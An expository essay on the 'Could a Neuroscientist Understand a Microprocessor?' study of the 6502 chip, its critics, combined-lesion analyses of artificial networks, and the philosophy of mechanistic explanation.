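A tuning curve shows how a neuron's average spike rate changes with some property of a stimulus or movement. If a cell in the visual cortex spikes most in response to stripes at a certain tilt, its curve peaks at that tilt. Tuning curves are among the most common results in neuroscience, and researchers often use them to say what a neuron represents.

To draw tuning curves for transistors, Jonas and Kording counted each change from off to on as a spike. Whenever Space Invaders drew a pixel, they noted its brightness and counted each transistor's spikes over the previous 100 time steps. They then averaged the counts for each level of brightness. The games use only a few colours, so each curve has only a few points. Jonas and Kording chose Space Invaders because it covered the range of brightness most evenly.

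A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to pixel brightness. Some had a single preferred brightness, and others had more complicated tuning curves. Jonas and Kording published five examples, none of which has a direct role in setting the brightness of a pixel. They think the tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game.

For example, suppose the program does a lot of adding while it draws rows of bright invaders, and very little while it draws the black space below them. Transistors in the adder will then spike more often when the pixels are bright, even if they are only keeping score. As with the barometer and the storm, there is a shared cause, because the stage of the program affects both the adder and the picture. An experimenter could test this by changing the colour of the invaders and leaving the rest of the program alone. If the adder has no part in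 setting the colour, its activity would stay the same.

The talk's remedy was to run many programs and relate each transistor's activity to the instruction the chip is carrying out. Transistors in the adder would then stand out as active during additions. This requires already knowing that the chip executes instructions. According to the slides, the lack of such knowledge is the main problem for both chips and brains.

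### Correlations among 64 transistors

Perhaps transistors have to be studied in groups. Jonas and Kording picked 64 at random from those that spiked at close to the average rate, and looked at the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. For each short interval they recorded which of the 64 had spiked, a pattern that neuroscientists call a spike word.

The transistors were coordinated, although most pairs showed little or no correlation. Shuffling the data to break any coordination between them greatly changed how often a word contained a given number of spikes, which would not have happened if they had acted independently.

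The stair lamp has this property in an extreme form. If the residents leave the switches in all four combinations equally often, you can't tell from one switch whether the lamp is on or what position the other switch is in. Yet any two of the three determine the third. The number of them that are "up" or "on" is always zero or two. If the three were independent, with the same frequencies, that number would be one or three half the time.

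Researchers have found that pairs of neurons are weakly correlated while larger groups are strongly coordinated, and they often take this as a clue to how neurons interact. Transistors on the chip interact simply, only by changing the voltages on wires, yet their statistics were remarkably similar to those of neurons. Finding this pattern in a brain is therefore compatible with very simple interactions as well as complicated ones.

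### Rhythms in regional averages

An electrode in the brain often picks up the combined electrical activity of many cells around it, which neuroscientists call the local field potential. Jonas and Kording calculated an equivalent for several regions of the chip while it ran Donkey Kong. For each region, they added up the switching of all the transistors, giving more weight to those near the region's centre, and smoothed the result over time.

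The signals looked a lot like recordings from a brain. Their strength fell with frequency roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the frequency reduced it by about the same factor. Some neuroscientists regard this as a sign of self-organized criticality, a state in which a system keeps itself at the boundary between order and disorder. Regions of the chip also had their own rhythms, and similar rhythms in brains have led to theories about how brain regions communicate.

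In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of what the program is doing. For instance, on a chip running at a million cycles per second, a loop that takes 50 clock cycles repeats 20,000 times a second, so any transistor used once in the loop has a rhythm at that frequency. Adding a two-cycle instruction lowers the frequency to about 19,200 without any change to the circuit. Neither interpretation is right for the chip, because its circuits don't use the rhythms to communicate and there is no good reason to think that a 6502 organizes itself into a critical state.

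Jonas and Kording expected the chip's activity to be concentrated at a few frequencies and were surprised that the spectrum was smooth. The chip produced a wide range of frequencies with one kind of switch, whereas neuroscientists sometimes attribute a similar range in the brain to the variety of its cells and chemical signals.

### Granger causality

Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, is a way of looking for causal links in recordings without intervening. It compares two forecasts of a signal Y. The first forecast uses only the past values of Y, and the second also uses the past values of another signal, X:

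Y_t = a₁Y_{t−1} + … + a_pY_{t−p} + e_t

Y_t = b₁Y_{t−1} + … + b_pY_{t−p} + c₁X_{t−1} + … + c_pX_{t−p} + u_t

Here p is the number of past values, and e_t and u_t are the errors of the first and second forecasts. If the second forecast beats the first by more than chance would explain, X "Granger-causes" Y. A common measure of strength is ln(variance of e / variance of u), which is 0 if X doesn't improve the forecast and about 0.69 if X halves the variance of the errors.

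One signal can Granger-cause another without actually causing it. A barometer Granger-causes storms because its past readings improve on a forecast made from past storms alone. A stricter version, conditional Granger causality, adds the past values of all the other recorded signals to the forecasts with and without the barometer readings. This would remove the barometer's link to storms if the recordings fully captured the state of the atmosphere, but it can't correct for an unrecorded common cause.

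Jonas and Kording applied the conditional version to averages from five regions of the chip, using 100 one-millisecond recordings from each game and 20 past values of each signal. Two regions were parts of the decoder, and the other three contained the flags, some of the registers and parts of the accumulator.

| Link | Result | Known design |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder to flags | Present | Real |
| Decoder to registers | Present | Real |
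| Registers to accumulator | Present | Real |
| Between the two parts of the decoder | Present in Donkey Kong | The parts work independently |
| Accumulator to registers | Absent in Pitfall | The accumulator does affect the registers |

The false link within the decoder may come from a common cause, like the barometer's link to storms. Both parts of the decoder respond to the same opcode, which was not one of the five signals. If activity in one part tends to change slightly earlier, its past activity will help to forecast the other's. The missing link in Pitfall has several possible explanations. Pitfall may seldom have copied a number from the accumulator to another register during the recordings, since a program does this only when it reaches an instruction to do so. Averaging activity across a region could also hide the few transistors involved.

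The links the analysis got right contain little detail. For example, "Registers affect the accumulator" is true whether the chip copies a number into the accumulator or uses it in a calculation. The slides give "No idea!" as the answer to what would make Granger causality and the regional averages work.

### Six dimensions and 25 known signals

The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. A plot of their activity over time showed that some were quiet and others busy, with repeating patterns that differed from game to game. To make sense of so much data, neuroscientists often use dimensionality reduction, which approximates many signals as combinations of a few underlying ones.

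Jonas and Kording used a version of dimensionality reduction called non-negative matrix factorization. It starts with a table X that has a row for each transistor and a column for each time step. A computer looks for two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative numbers, whose product WH is as close as possible to X. Jonas and Kording chose six dimensions, so H contained six signals that varied over time, and W contained the amount of each signal in each transistor's activity. For 100,000 time steps of Space Invaders, X has 351 million entries, while W and H have about 621,000 between them.

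They then compared the six signals with 25 known signals inside the processor. One of the six closely followed the clock, and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third followed the read-write signal, which determines whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it. All three are important to the chip, and the first two fit the two-phase clock it needs.

This was the most encouraging result of the study, but it depended a good deal on what Jonas and Kording already knew. They chose six dimensions because six gave the results that were easiest to interpret. They compared those six signals with 25 others, which gives 150 correlations, and published the clearest. Only someone who knows the chip can draw up the list of 25. The discovery was also modest, since learning that a chip has a clock doesn't explain how it adds. Jonas and Kording point out in the 2016 preprint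 that signals this widespread would probably have shown up in much simpler recordings.

Jonas and Kording give several reasons why the method didn't find more. The games were only starting up, so many of the chip's operations may have rarely occurred. The method can represent a transistor's activity only as a weighted sum of signals, but a NAND gate's output is not a weighted sum of its inputs. The method also can't represent small circuits as parts of larger ones.

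### What kind of knowledge the methods produced

Most of these results, including the wiring groups, tuning curves, spike words, rhythms and six dimensions, are largely accurate descriptions of the chip's structure or activity. The mistakes arise when someone treats a description as an account of what a part is for, for example by concluding that a transistor represents brightness.

Researchers use Granger causality, a test of prediction, to infer causes, but on the chip it got some of them wrong. The study's most accurate predictive model was the simulator itself, yet researchers still have to analyse its output just as they would the chip's.

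The lesions established causal facts. Jonas and Kording tested 3,510 transistors in three games and got more than 10,000 results, each showing whether one game starts when one transistor is stuck on. Science News wrote that they had "discovered almost nothing", which is unfair to this part of the work. But Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would hold for other games. The results also include nothing about an adder or a carry, which someone would need to explain why a given lesion stops one game and spares another.

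"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" concludes that the methods "reveal interesting structure in the data but do not meaningfully describe the hierarchy" of the chip's information processing. Its claim about brains is more cautious. The result "suggests" that current methods of analysis "may fall short of producing meaningful understanding of neural systems", however much data researchers collect. The experiment supports this point about the amount of data better than it supports any claim about variety, because the recordings were complete but came from only three programs starting up. According to the slides, researchers need far more data, from far more different states of the chip, but data alone won't solve the problem.

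Jonas and Kording limited their conclusion about the microprocessor to current methods, writing that neuroscientists "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". They suggested that experiments that isolate one computation and methods that search for hierarchical structure, among other things, might help. They also thought better theory would make an obvious difference, because someone who knew that microprocessors contain adders could have looked for one.

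## Does the microprocessor result carry over to brains?

Jonas and Kording used the chip study to argue for a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that researchers should test their methods on systems whose workings they already know. The strong claim is that collecting more data will not lead to an understanding of the brain as long as researchers analyse the data with current methods. For the chip to test a method, it only has to produce data the method can handle. The strong claim also requires that brains share whatever made the methods fail on the chip.

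According to Science News, when Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some people told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others told him he was attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, said the study put into words what most thoughtful people already believed. *On like Donkey Kong* (Cocks, 2016) quotes two more reactions. Ed Yong's article in *The Atlantic* presented the results as "a wake-up call for the whole field". The cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming recalled being warned as a psychology student that if a radio whistles after you remove a part, it doesn't follow that the part was there to stop the whistling.

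### Differences between chips and brains

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a brain can respond differently to the same situation, while a computer is supposed to respond the same way every time. Brains have redundant circuits that can take over when others fail. Their connections change as they learn, and they evolved over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the 6502. Jonas and Kording listed many of these differences themselves and wrote that "we should be skeptical about generalizing from processors to the brain". They added that brains work more slowly than the chip but do far more in parallel, and that a typical neuron has orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor.

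Jonas and Kording defended comparing the chip to a brain by arguing that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. The chip has one kind of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of kinds of neurons. It has only a few thousand parts, none of them behaves randomly, and an experimenter can change any of them. Brains also share some of the features that made the chip hard to analyse, such as rhythms and modules that can switch their inputs and outputs. They therefore saw little reason to expect the methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

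This is a good answer to the objection about noise, since a method that fails on clean data will probably not do better on noisy data. It is less convincing about parallelism, which may help some methods. If an animal moves in the average direction preferred by its active neurons, silencing the cells that prefer the left makes its movements drift to the right, which is a good clue to what those cells contribute. On the chip, one wrong carry can stop a game altogether, which gives no such clue about the part that failed.

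Lesions in real brains can have graded effects of this kind. Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment by Vladimirov and colleagues (2018) on larval zebrafish. They moved stripes beneath a fish to make it swim as if against a current, recorded nearly all of its neurons as it swam, and then destroyed small groups of cells with a laser. Some of these lesions made the fish swim less vigorously, as expected. But destroying cells in an area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. A change in swimming is more informative than a microprocessor crash, though it is evidently not always easier to interpret.

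Sejnowski also objected that a chip can run any number of programs, while in the brain "the software is the hardware". If he is right, the lack of game-specific parts in the 6502 is no evidence that brains lack task-specific parts. Jonas and Kording conceded that a large mammal's brain is far more specialized than the processor, and that damage to a single neuron can markedly change the behaviour of a fly or a worm. But they added that specialization by region is only a rough approximation, because even the primary visual cortex contains very different cells side by side.

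The lesion result is still useful as a counterexample. Losing certain transistors stopped only one game, in a chip with no parts for particular games, so finding the same pattern in a brain doesn't prove that a part is specialized. This holds however much chips and brains differ, but only studies of brains can show how often the inference goes wrong there. One such study, by Tremblay and colleagues, found that researchers could decode information about a task from regions of monkeys' brains that had no causal role in it. The finding closely resembles the one about transistors that were tuned to brightness but had no direct role in setting it. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, cite the study as evidence that what a region represents can differ from what it contributes.

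### Ten seconds without a player

Jonas and Kording agreed that ten seconds of start-up without a player did not isolate any one computation. They argued that neuroscientists have the same problem, because even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement at once. But neuroscientists often work hard to design tasks that separate these processes, and Jonas and Kording did not try to do this for the chip.

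In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) thought that even recording a complete game with a human player and analysing it with better algorithms would have failed, because nobody had a hypothesis about the behaviour to test. They recommended starting with the game. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how objects move on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip produces that behaviour.

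Their best example is the barn owl, which can locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to turn this time difference into a direction. Signals from the two ears travel along paths of different lengths to a row of cells, and each cell responds most when both signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the most active cell is the one whose path from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer. The position of that cell in the row indicates where the sound came from. Experimenters who knew what to look for later found delay paths and coincidence-detecting cells in the owl's brain. Gerbils solve the same problem differently, so the hypothesis could have been wrong about owls, and the experimenters were not just reading an expected answer into the data.

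Experimenters can miss a neural mechanism when they misjudge the behaviour, as research on weakly electric fish shows. These fish find prey by sensing distortions in an electric field that they generate. For years researchers applied distortions across the whole fish, which the fish interpret as communication from other fish. Prey distort only a small part of the field. Once researchers imitated that, they discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that processes local signals differently from those that cover the whole fish.

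Starting from behaviour would have helped with the chip, but only up to a point. Someone who noticed that the score goes up by fixed amounts might have looked for an adder. But Krakauer and colleagues said that understanding the chip would mean discovering its cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. Studying one game can't reveal that cycle, because a circuit built to play only Space Invaders could produce the same picture without fetching any instructions. A better clue is that the same chip plays three different games when someone changes the program.

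Jonas and Kording agreed with much of this criticism. They called their use of the methods naïve, and Jonas told Science News that the results should make researchers wary of collecting big datasets without theories to guide the experiments. They were more hopeful than Krakauer and colleagues about new methods of analysis. They also pointed out that the number of possible models of the brain is enormous, so researchers who test one guess after another may never find the right one unless the brain is fairly simple.

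### Interventions the study left out

Benster objected that the study never stimulated parts of the chip directly. An experimenter can completely describe what a NAND gate does by setting its two inputs to each of their four combinations and reading the output. A one-bit adder has three inputs, so it takes eight tests. A byte-wide adder has 17 inputs, counting the carry, so it takes 131,072 tests, which is easy in a simulation.

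This method recovers the right function if the experimenter draws the circuit's boundary correctly. If the boundary cuts through a register, the same inputs can give different outputs, depending on what the register held before. Benster accepted that finding the right boundary is the harder problem in the brain, because nobody knows what its modules are or whether they form a hierarchy like the chip's.

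Jonas and Kording described their lesions as removing transistors, but the lesions forced transistors on, which can have the opposite effect. In an inverter, forcing the transistor on holds the output at 0, whereas removing it leaves the output at 1. In a brain, this would be closer to making a neuron fire constantly than to destroying it. The 1,565 harmless lesions therefore don't show how many transistors the chip could do without, and removing transistors would probably have produced different numbers. This objection doesn't support the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor, though, because a carry stuck at either value can stop one game but not another.

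### Artificial networks as test systems

According to Communications of the ACM, Jonas hoped to extend the analysis to much larger processors. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed artificial neural networks as a test system closer to the brain. These networks consist of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and converts the total into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the network can do a task, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Researchers can record and change everything in the network, but its designers don't know in advance how it will do the task.

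Lindsay graded the outcomes of applying a method to a network. The lowest grade is for results that nobody can interpret, the second for results that offer some intuition but suggest no experiment, and the third for results that lead to a testable prediction. The top grade is for results that lead to a prediction that a further experiment confirms. For example, suppose researchers train a network to recognize digits in noisy images, and a method separates its activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If the separation is real, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate, and the method earns the top grade only if that happens. Lindsay also wanted researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and report every result, since unpublished failures make a method look better than it is.

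She considered it an advantage that nobody knows beforehand how a trained network works, because researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it. The chip study's dimensionality reduction was open to this risk. But a known design also reveals what a method missed. We can tell that Granger causality missed a link in Pitfall only because we know the connection exists. Researchers working on a trained network might never notice such an omission. Artificial networks are also poor tests for some of the chip study's methods, since most of these networks have nothing like the brain's rhythms or local field potentials.

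Lindsay reviewed several earlier tests. Studies of single units found that strong tuning mattered much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would expect, and was sometimes associated with worse performance. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that, for networks with feedback connections, a common way of comparing patterns of activity was sensitive to features unrelated to the networks' function. Analysing how the activity changed over time gave more consistent insight into the computation. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, likewise found that scores for how similarly two systems respond are of limited use for identifying how they are organized.

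Lindsay and David Bau again argued for such tests in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023) and asked what the results would show about networks, brains and the methods.

### Lesions in combination

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, also used Space Invaders, but with an artificial neural network playing the game. The network had only 19 neurons and 51 connections, and an evolutionary algorithm had selected its wiring. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human. Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned each neuron and connection individually, by cutting connections rather than forcing anything on, and measured the score over 8,192 games per lesion.

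The results looked contradictory. The most damaging single lesion was to neuron 0's connection to itself, but silencing neuron 0 altogether, which cut that connection and ten others, did almost no harm.

Lesioning several parts at once resolved the contradiction. Neuron 0 stands for "do nothing". An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself keeps it quiet. Cutting the self-connection lets the input take over, so the player freezes. Cutting the input as well removes the problem. A simplified version with invented scores looks like this:

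| Self-connection | Input to neuron 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 300 |
| Cut | Intact | 0 |
| Intact | Cut | 300 |
| Cut | Cut | 300 |

Cutting only the input changes nothing, so single lesions would suggest that it doesn't matter. To take combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. The calculation starts with every part cut and restores the parts one at a time. Restoring part i changes the score by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S is the set of parts already restored and v is the score. The Shapley value of part i is the average of this change over all possible orders of restoring the parts.

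In the simplified case, the two connections can be restored in either order. Restoring the self-connection first adds nothing, while restoring it after the input adds 300, so its Shapley value is 150. Restoring the input first subtracts 300, while restoring it second changes nothing, so its value is −150. The real network showed the same pattern. The self-connection had the highest value of any connection, the input to neuron 0 had a large negative value, and neuron 0 ranked as the most important.

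Something similar happens in living brains. In 1966 James Sprague reported that a second lesion could partly restore a cat's vision after a first had impaired it. Fakhar and Hilgetag's network suggests that competition between two parts is enough to produce such an effect, without relearning.

They also found that agreement between two methods can be misleading. The single lesions that lowered the score most also tended to change the correlations between neurons most. A researcher might have taken this to confirm the single-lesion ranking, but the changes in correlations were unrelated to the Shapley values.

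Fakhar and Hilgetag called the results of single lesions biased. That is a little harsh, because a single lesion correctly shows what happens when one part fails and everything else works. It doesn't show how the parts interact. Shapley values show which parts are worth examining, but they don't explain the interaction either, as the two researchers acknowledged. To find the mechanism, they had to examine the activity of those parts, and it helped that they knew neuron 0 meant "do nothing".

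The method also requires a great many lesions. There are more than two quadrillion ways to cut some of 51 connections, so Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from about 70,000 combinations of lesions. On the 6502, even testing every pair of transistors would take over six million lesions per game. Nothing comparable is currently possible in a living brain, and Fakhar and Hilgetag suggested using simulations to choose which lesions to try.

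### When activity is a good guide

Fakhar and colleagues, this time including Kording, used the same approach to test whether a neuron's activity shows what it contributes. They began with 30 waves feeding into one artificial neuron. When the neuron simply added the waves, each wave's contribution to the output was identical to the wave. When the neuron also doubled the sum, each contribution doubled. But when it compressed the sum to fit between −1 and 1, as units in artificial networks often do, the contributions no longer had a simple relationship to the waves.

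They then trained a small network to continue an irregular signal. One of its neurons was almost inactive but contributed a lot to the output, because later steps amplified its activity. Recordings can therefore be a good guide to a neuron's contribution if everything after it only adds and scales its signal, but most circuits of interest, including the gates on the 6502, do more than add and scale.

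*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends combined lesions to networks whose output has many parts. In a network that generates pictures of faces, the method measures each unit's contribution to every pixel, instead of giving the unit one score for the whole picture. A similar measure for the chip would preserve much of the detail that a start-or-fail test loses.

*Connectomes*, a review of research on brain wiring maps, describes a simulation of a whole fly brain built from a wiring map, in which each neuron follows a simple rule for adding up its inputs and spiking. Researchers used it to predict what silencing or activating particular neurons would do, then confirmed predictions in living flies. As with the chip's simulator, correct predictions about silenced neurons don't explain why silencing them has those effects. The wiring map shows which neurons can influence each other but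 not how strongly, and the review describes plans to measure those strengths by stimulating neurons with light.

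## What makes an explanation mechanistic?

Over the past few decades, philosophers known as the new mechanists have tried to state what an explanation needs beyond correct predictions. They worked largely from episodes in the history of biology and took several test cases from neuroscience.

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published the best-known definition of mechanisms in 2000: "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) explains that many philosophers have since dropped both "regular"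 and "function", because a mechanism may work only once and may serve no purpose.

Organization distinguishes a mechanism from a mere collection of parts. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, gives the concentration of a fluid as an example of a property that doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged. A microprocessor's weight doesn't depend on arrangement either, but its ability to add does. If someone swaps two wires in the adder, it may no longer output 16 for 15 + 1.

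An explanation doesn't have to describe a mechanism. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) imagine that Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, where R is a constant. At constant pressure, warming the gas from 20 to 50 degrees Celsius increases its volume by about 10 percent. Combined with the fact that Anna heated the balloon, the law helps explain why it popped. The law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only states that they do. To explain that, we have to describe the gas molecules, which speed up when heated and hit the balloon's wall harder.

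Explaining the pop by what happened beforehand is etiological, while explaining the expansion by the molecules is constitutive. Only constitutive explanations have to describe a mechanism. Siegel and Craver use this distinction to answer James Woodward and Michael Rescorla, who had accused mechanists of denying that the gas law explains anything. The accusation does fit Wesley Salmon, who thought the law left out the actual causal processes.

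### Which parts belong to a mechanism

Most of a processor has nothing to do with adding 15 and 1, so an account of addition needs a way to pick out the parts that matter. Many mechanists start from Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, in which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must override X's usual causes and affect Y only through X. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver applies the test to a rooster whose crowing reliably predicts the dawn. Altering the rooster's body clock could change when it crows but not when the sun rises, so the crowing doesn't cause the dawn.

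Woodward also holds that the more what-if questions an explanation answers, the deeper it is. Craver uses Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees to show what can go wrong without such answers. The animals used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end that kept the peanut out of the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept inserting the stick at the same end. They had apparently learned a rule that worked for the original tube without learning why it worked.

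Woodward's test applies to a cause and a separate effect. Craver proposed a condition, mutual manipulability, for relating a mechanism to its own parts. A part belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour if it lies inside the system, changing the part changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. The carry from column 3 to column 4 of the 6502's adder meets this condition. Holding the carry at 0 makes 15 + 1 come out as 0, and having the chip add 15 and 1 instead of 5 and 2 changes the carry from 0 to 1. The power supply does not meet the condition because, although cutting the power stops all addition, the supply stays at 5 volts whether or not the chip is adding.

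Critics have found several problems with this condition. Craver offered it only as a sufficient condition, because some parts that seem relevant don't meet it. The chip's clock is plausibly one of them, since it runs at the same rate whatever the chip is doing, yet without it a register could store a half-finished sum. Lesioning parts one at a time can also miss relevant ones. In Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network, cutting one connection had no effect unless another was already cut.

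However, some by-products seem to pass the test. A modern processor gets hotter when it works harder and makes mistakes when it gets too hot, but the heat is not part of how it calculates.

A more technical objection concerns interventions on the whole. The chip's adding consists of the activity of its transistors, so an experimenter can't make it add without also changing what the transistors do. Woodward's interventions are supposed to change one thing and leave everything else to follow from it, but this one changes the supposed cause and the supposed effect in a single act. Many philosophers also doubt that a whole can cause changes in its own parts, since cause and effect should be distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that these criticisms have led many to treat mutual manipulability as a kind of evidence and to look elsewhere for a definition of a component.

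Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich suggested a replacement in 2021 that treats a component as a causal link between a mechanism's input and its output. In the adder, changing the input from 15 + 1 to 5 + 2 changes the carry, and changing the carry changes the sum. Both are ordinary causal claims, and neither requires the whole to act on its parts. The two experiments stay the same, but the proposal describes the experimenter as intervening on the input instead of on "adding". Someone still has to decide what counts as the input and the output.

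### Sketches and possible mechanisms

Mechanists call an account that names some real parts but still has gaps a mechanism sketch. Gaps do no harm when a diagram marks them with a question mark or an empty box, but words can hide them. Craver lists "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" and "represent" as terms that often stand in for an unknown activity. "The hippocampus encodes memories" may sound like an explanation, but it leaves out what happens during the encoding.

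An account of a mechanism can be complete and still be wrong about how a particular system works. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply 2 by 3, because sliding one along the other adds the lengths log 2 and log 3 to give log 6. People don't multiply this way in their heads, so the sticks are only a how-possibly model of human multiplication. Such a model describes a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, whereas a how-actually model describes the one that does.

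Povich points out that these faults need different remedies. A sketch needs more detail, whereas a how-possibly model needs evidence and may not have to change. The two wires and the controller were both how-possibly models of the stair lamp until someone cut a wire to find out which was behind the plaster.

Evidence for a mechanism includes evidence that its parts exist. Craver lists some signs that a part is real: it has a stable set of properties, several independent techniques detect it, researchers can use it to change other things, and it exists under the conditions in which the phenomenon occurs. The part must also be relevant to that phenomenon. Craver admits that there is no clear threshold for deciding when a supposed part meets these criteria.

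### The 3M requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned these ideas into a condition on models. They called it model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. It has two clauses:

- (a) The variables in the model correspond to parts, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon.
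- (b) The dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's parts.

The stair lamp shows what the condition adds to getting the right answers. Here are two formulas for when the lamp is on:

1. The switches are in different positions.
2. (Bottom up and top down) or (bottom down and top up).

The two formulas are logically equivalent, so no observation of the working lamp could favour one over the other. But if the lamp has two wires, each bracket in formula 2 corresponds to one of them. Current flows through wire A when the bottom switch is up and the top one is down, and through wire B when these positions are reversed. Someone who reads the formula this way can predict the effect of cutting A by crossing out the first bracket, which they can't do with formula 1 because no part of it corresponds to A. If the plaster conceals a controller instead, formula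 2 is just as accurate about the lamp, but its brackets no longer correspond to wires.

The formula can therefore meet 3M only if it is given a correct interpretation. Mechanists call models that meet neither clause phenomenal models, meaning that they describe a mechanism's inputs and outputs. Such models can also make excellent predictions.

### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model of the spike is the mechanists' most disputed test case. It gives the total current I across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre as a sum of four terms:

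I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

V is the voltage. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and C measures how much charge the membrane can store. The second and third terms are the currents of potassium and sodium ions. An ion is a charged atom or molecule. The last term is a small leak of other ions.

The potassium and sodium terms have the same structure. Conductance measures how easily an ion can flow through the membrane, and G_K is the membrane's greatest possible conductance for potassium. V_K is the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to flow in or out, so V − V_K measures the force driving it. The factor n⁴, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of G_K available at that moment. In the sodium term, m³h plays the same role. Further equations specify how n, m and h change with voltage and time.

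During a spike, m rises quickly, sodium flows into the cell, and the voltage goes up. The rising voltage increases m further, which lets in more sodium. Then h falls, which shuts off the sodium current, while n rises more slowly and lets potassium flow out, bringing the voltage back down.

Much of this meets 3M because the conductances, driving forces and currents are properties and activities of a real membrane. Craver objects to the variables n, m and h. Hodgkin and Huxley chose these variables and their exponents to fit their measurements. For example, raising n to the fourth power makes the potassium conductance rise slowly at first, since n⁴ is only about 0.06 when n has reached 0.5. They could have fitted the sodium data with one variable but found it easier with two. Craver quotes Michael Mauk's remark that a table of numbers could have replaced the formulas for the conductances.

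Hodgkin and Huxley did have a mechanism in mind, in which potassium might cross the membrane only where four particles had moved into position at once. If each is in position with probability n, independently of the others, the probability that all four are is n⁴. Sodium would need three activating molecules in place and no blocking molecule, which gives m³h. But they warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this mechanism, because very different equations might have fitted equally well. Craver concludes that the particles were at best a how-possibly model. He compares the gating variables n, m and h to the circles in Ptolemy's astronomy, which gave the right positions for planets without showing what moved them.

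Researchers later found that the ions pass through channels, proteins with a pore that opens and closes. The idea took time to win acceptance. Between 1965 and 1973, according to the biophysicist Bertil Hille, prominent scientists at meetings of the Biophysical Society would ask anyone who said "channel" to declare that the word had no mechanistic implications. Biochemists then isolated and sequenced the proteins, and others recorded currents through single channels. Changes in voltage make the channels change shape, and a ball of protein on a chain can plug the sodium channel's pore unless the chain is cut. Craver holds that scientists had modelled the spike but did not explain it until they made discoveries like these.

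### Did Hodgkin and Huxley explain the spike?

Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, thinks Craver has misjudged the model. He notes that Hodgkin and Huxley, immediately after their warning, treated it as established that fairly simple changes in permeability in response to voltage "are a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" that the equations fitted.

Levy separates the question of what makes an individual channel open, which the model barely addresses, from the question of how events at many separate places in the membrane produce a spike in the whole fibre. He argues that the second question can be answered by assuming only that each channel lets through one kind of ion, is either open or closed, has a chance of being open that depends on the voltage, and acts independently of the others. The conductance of the whole membrane is then the sum of the conductances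 of the open channels, whatever the shape of the protein.

Random gates can produce a smooth current when there are many channels. If 100 channels each have a 25 percent chance of being open, typically about 25 are open, give or take 4, a variation of 17 percent. With a million channels, about 250,000 are open, give or take 430, a variation of less than 0.2 percent. The equations can therefore treat the conductance as if it varied smoothly.

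Hodgkin and Huxley never set out this picture systematically, but they had some evidence for it. They looked for the electrical signature of carrier molecules ferrying the ions across, and didn't find it. They also found that temperature affected how fast the conductance changed but not its maximum, as expected if warmth makes gates move faster without adding any. In 1980 Frederick Sigworth and Erwin Neher published recordings from single sodium channels. Each channel switched abruptly and at random, and several hundred of the recordings added together resembled the smooth current of a whole cell. This confirmed the main idea without anyone needing to know what a channel looked like.

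Marcel Weber had defended the Hodgkin and Huxley model on different grounds, stressing the physical laws it uses, such as Ohm's law for currents. Craver replied in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* that deriving the spike from physical laws is not enough to explain it. The example of the flagpole and its shadow supports him on this point, but it doesn't show that the model fails to explain the spike, because the model's equations also describe what causes the voltage to change.

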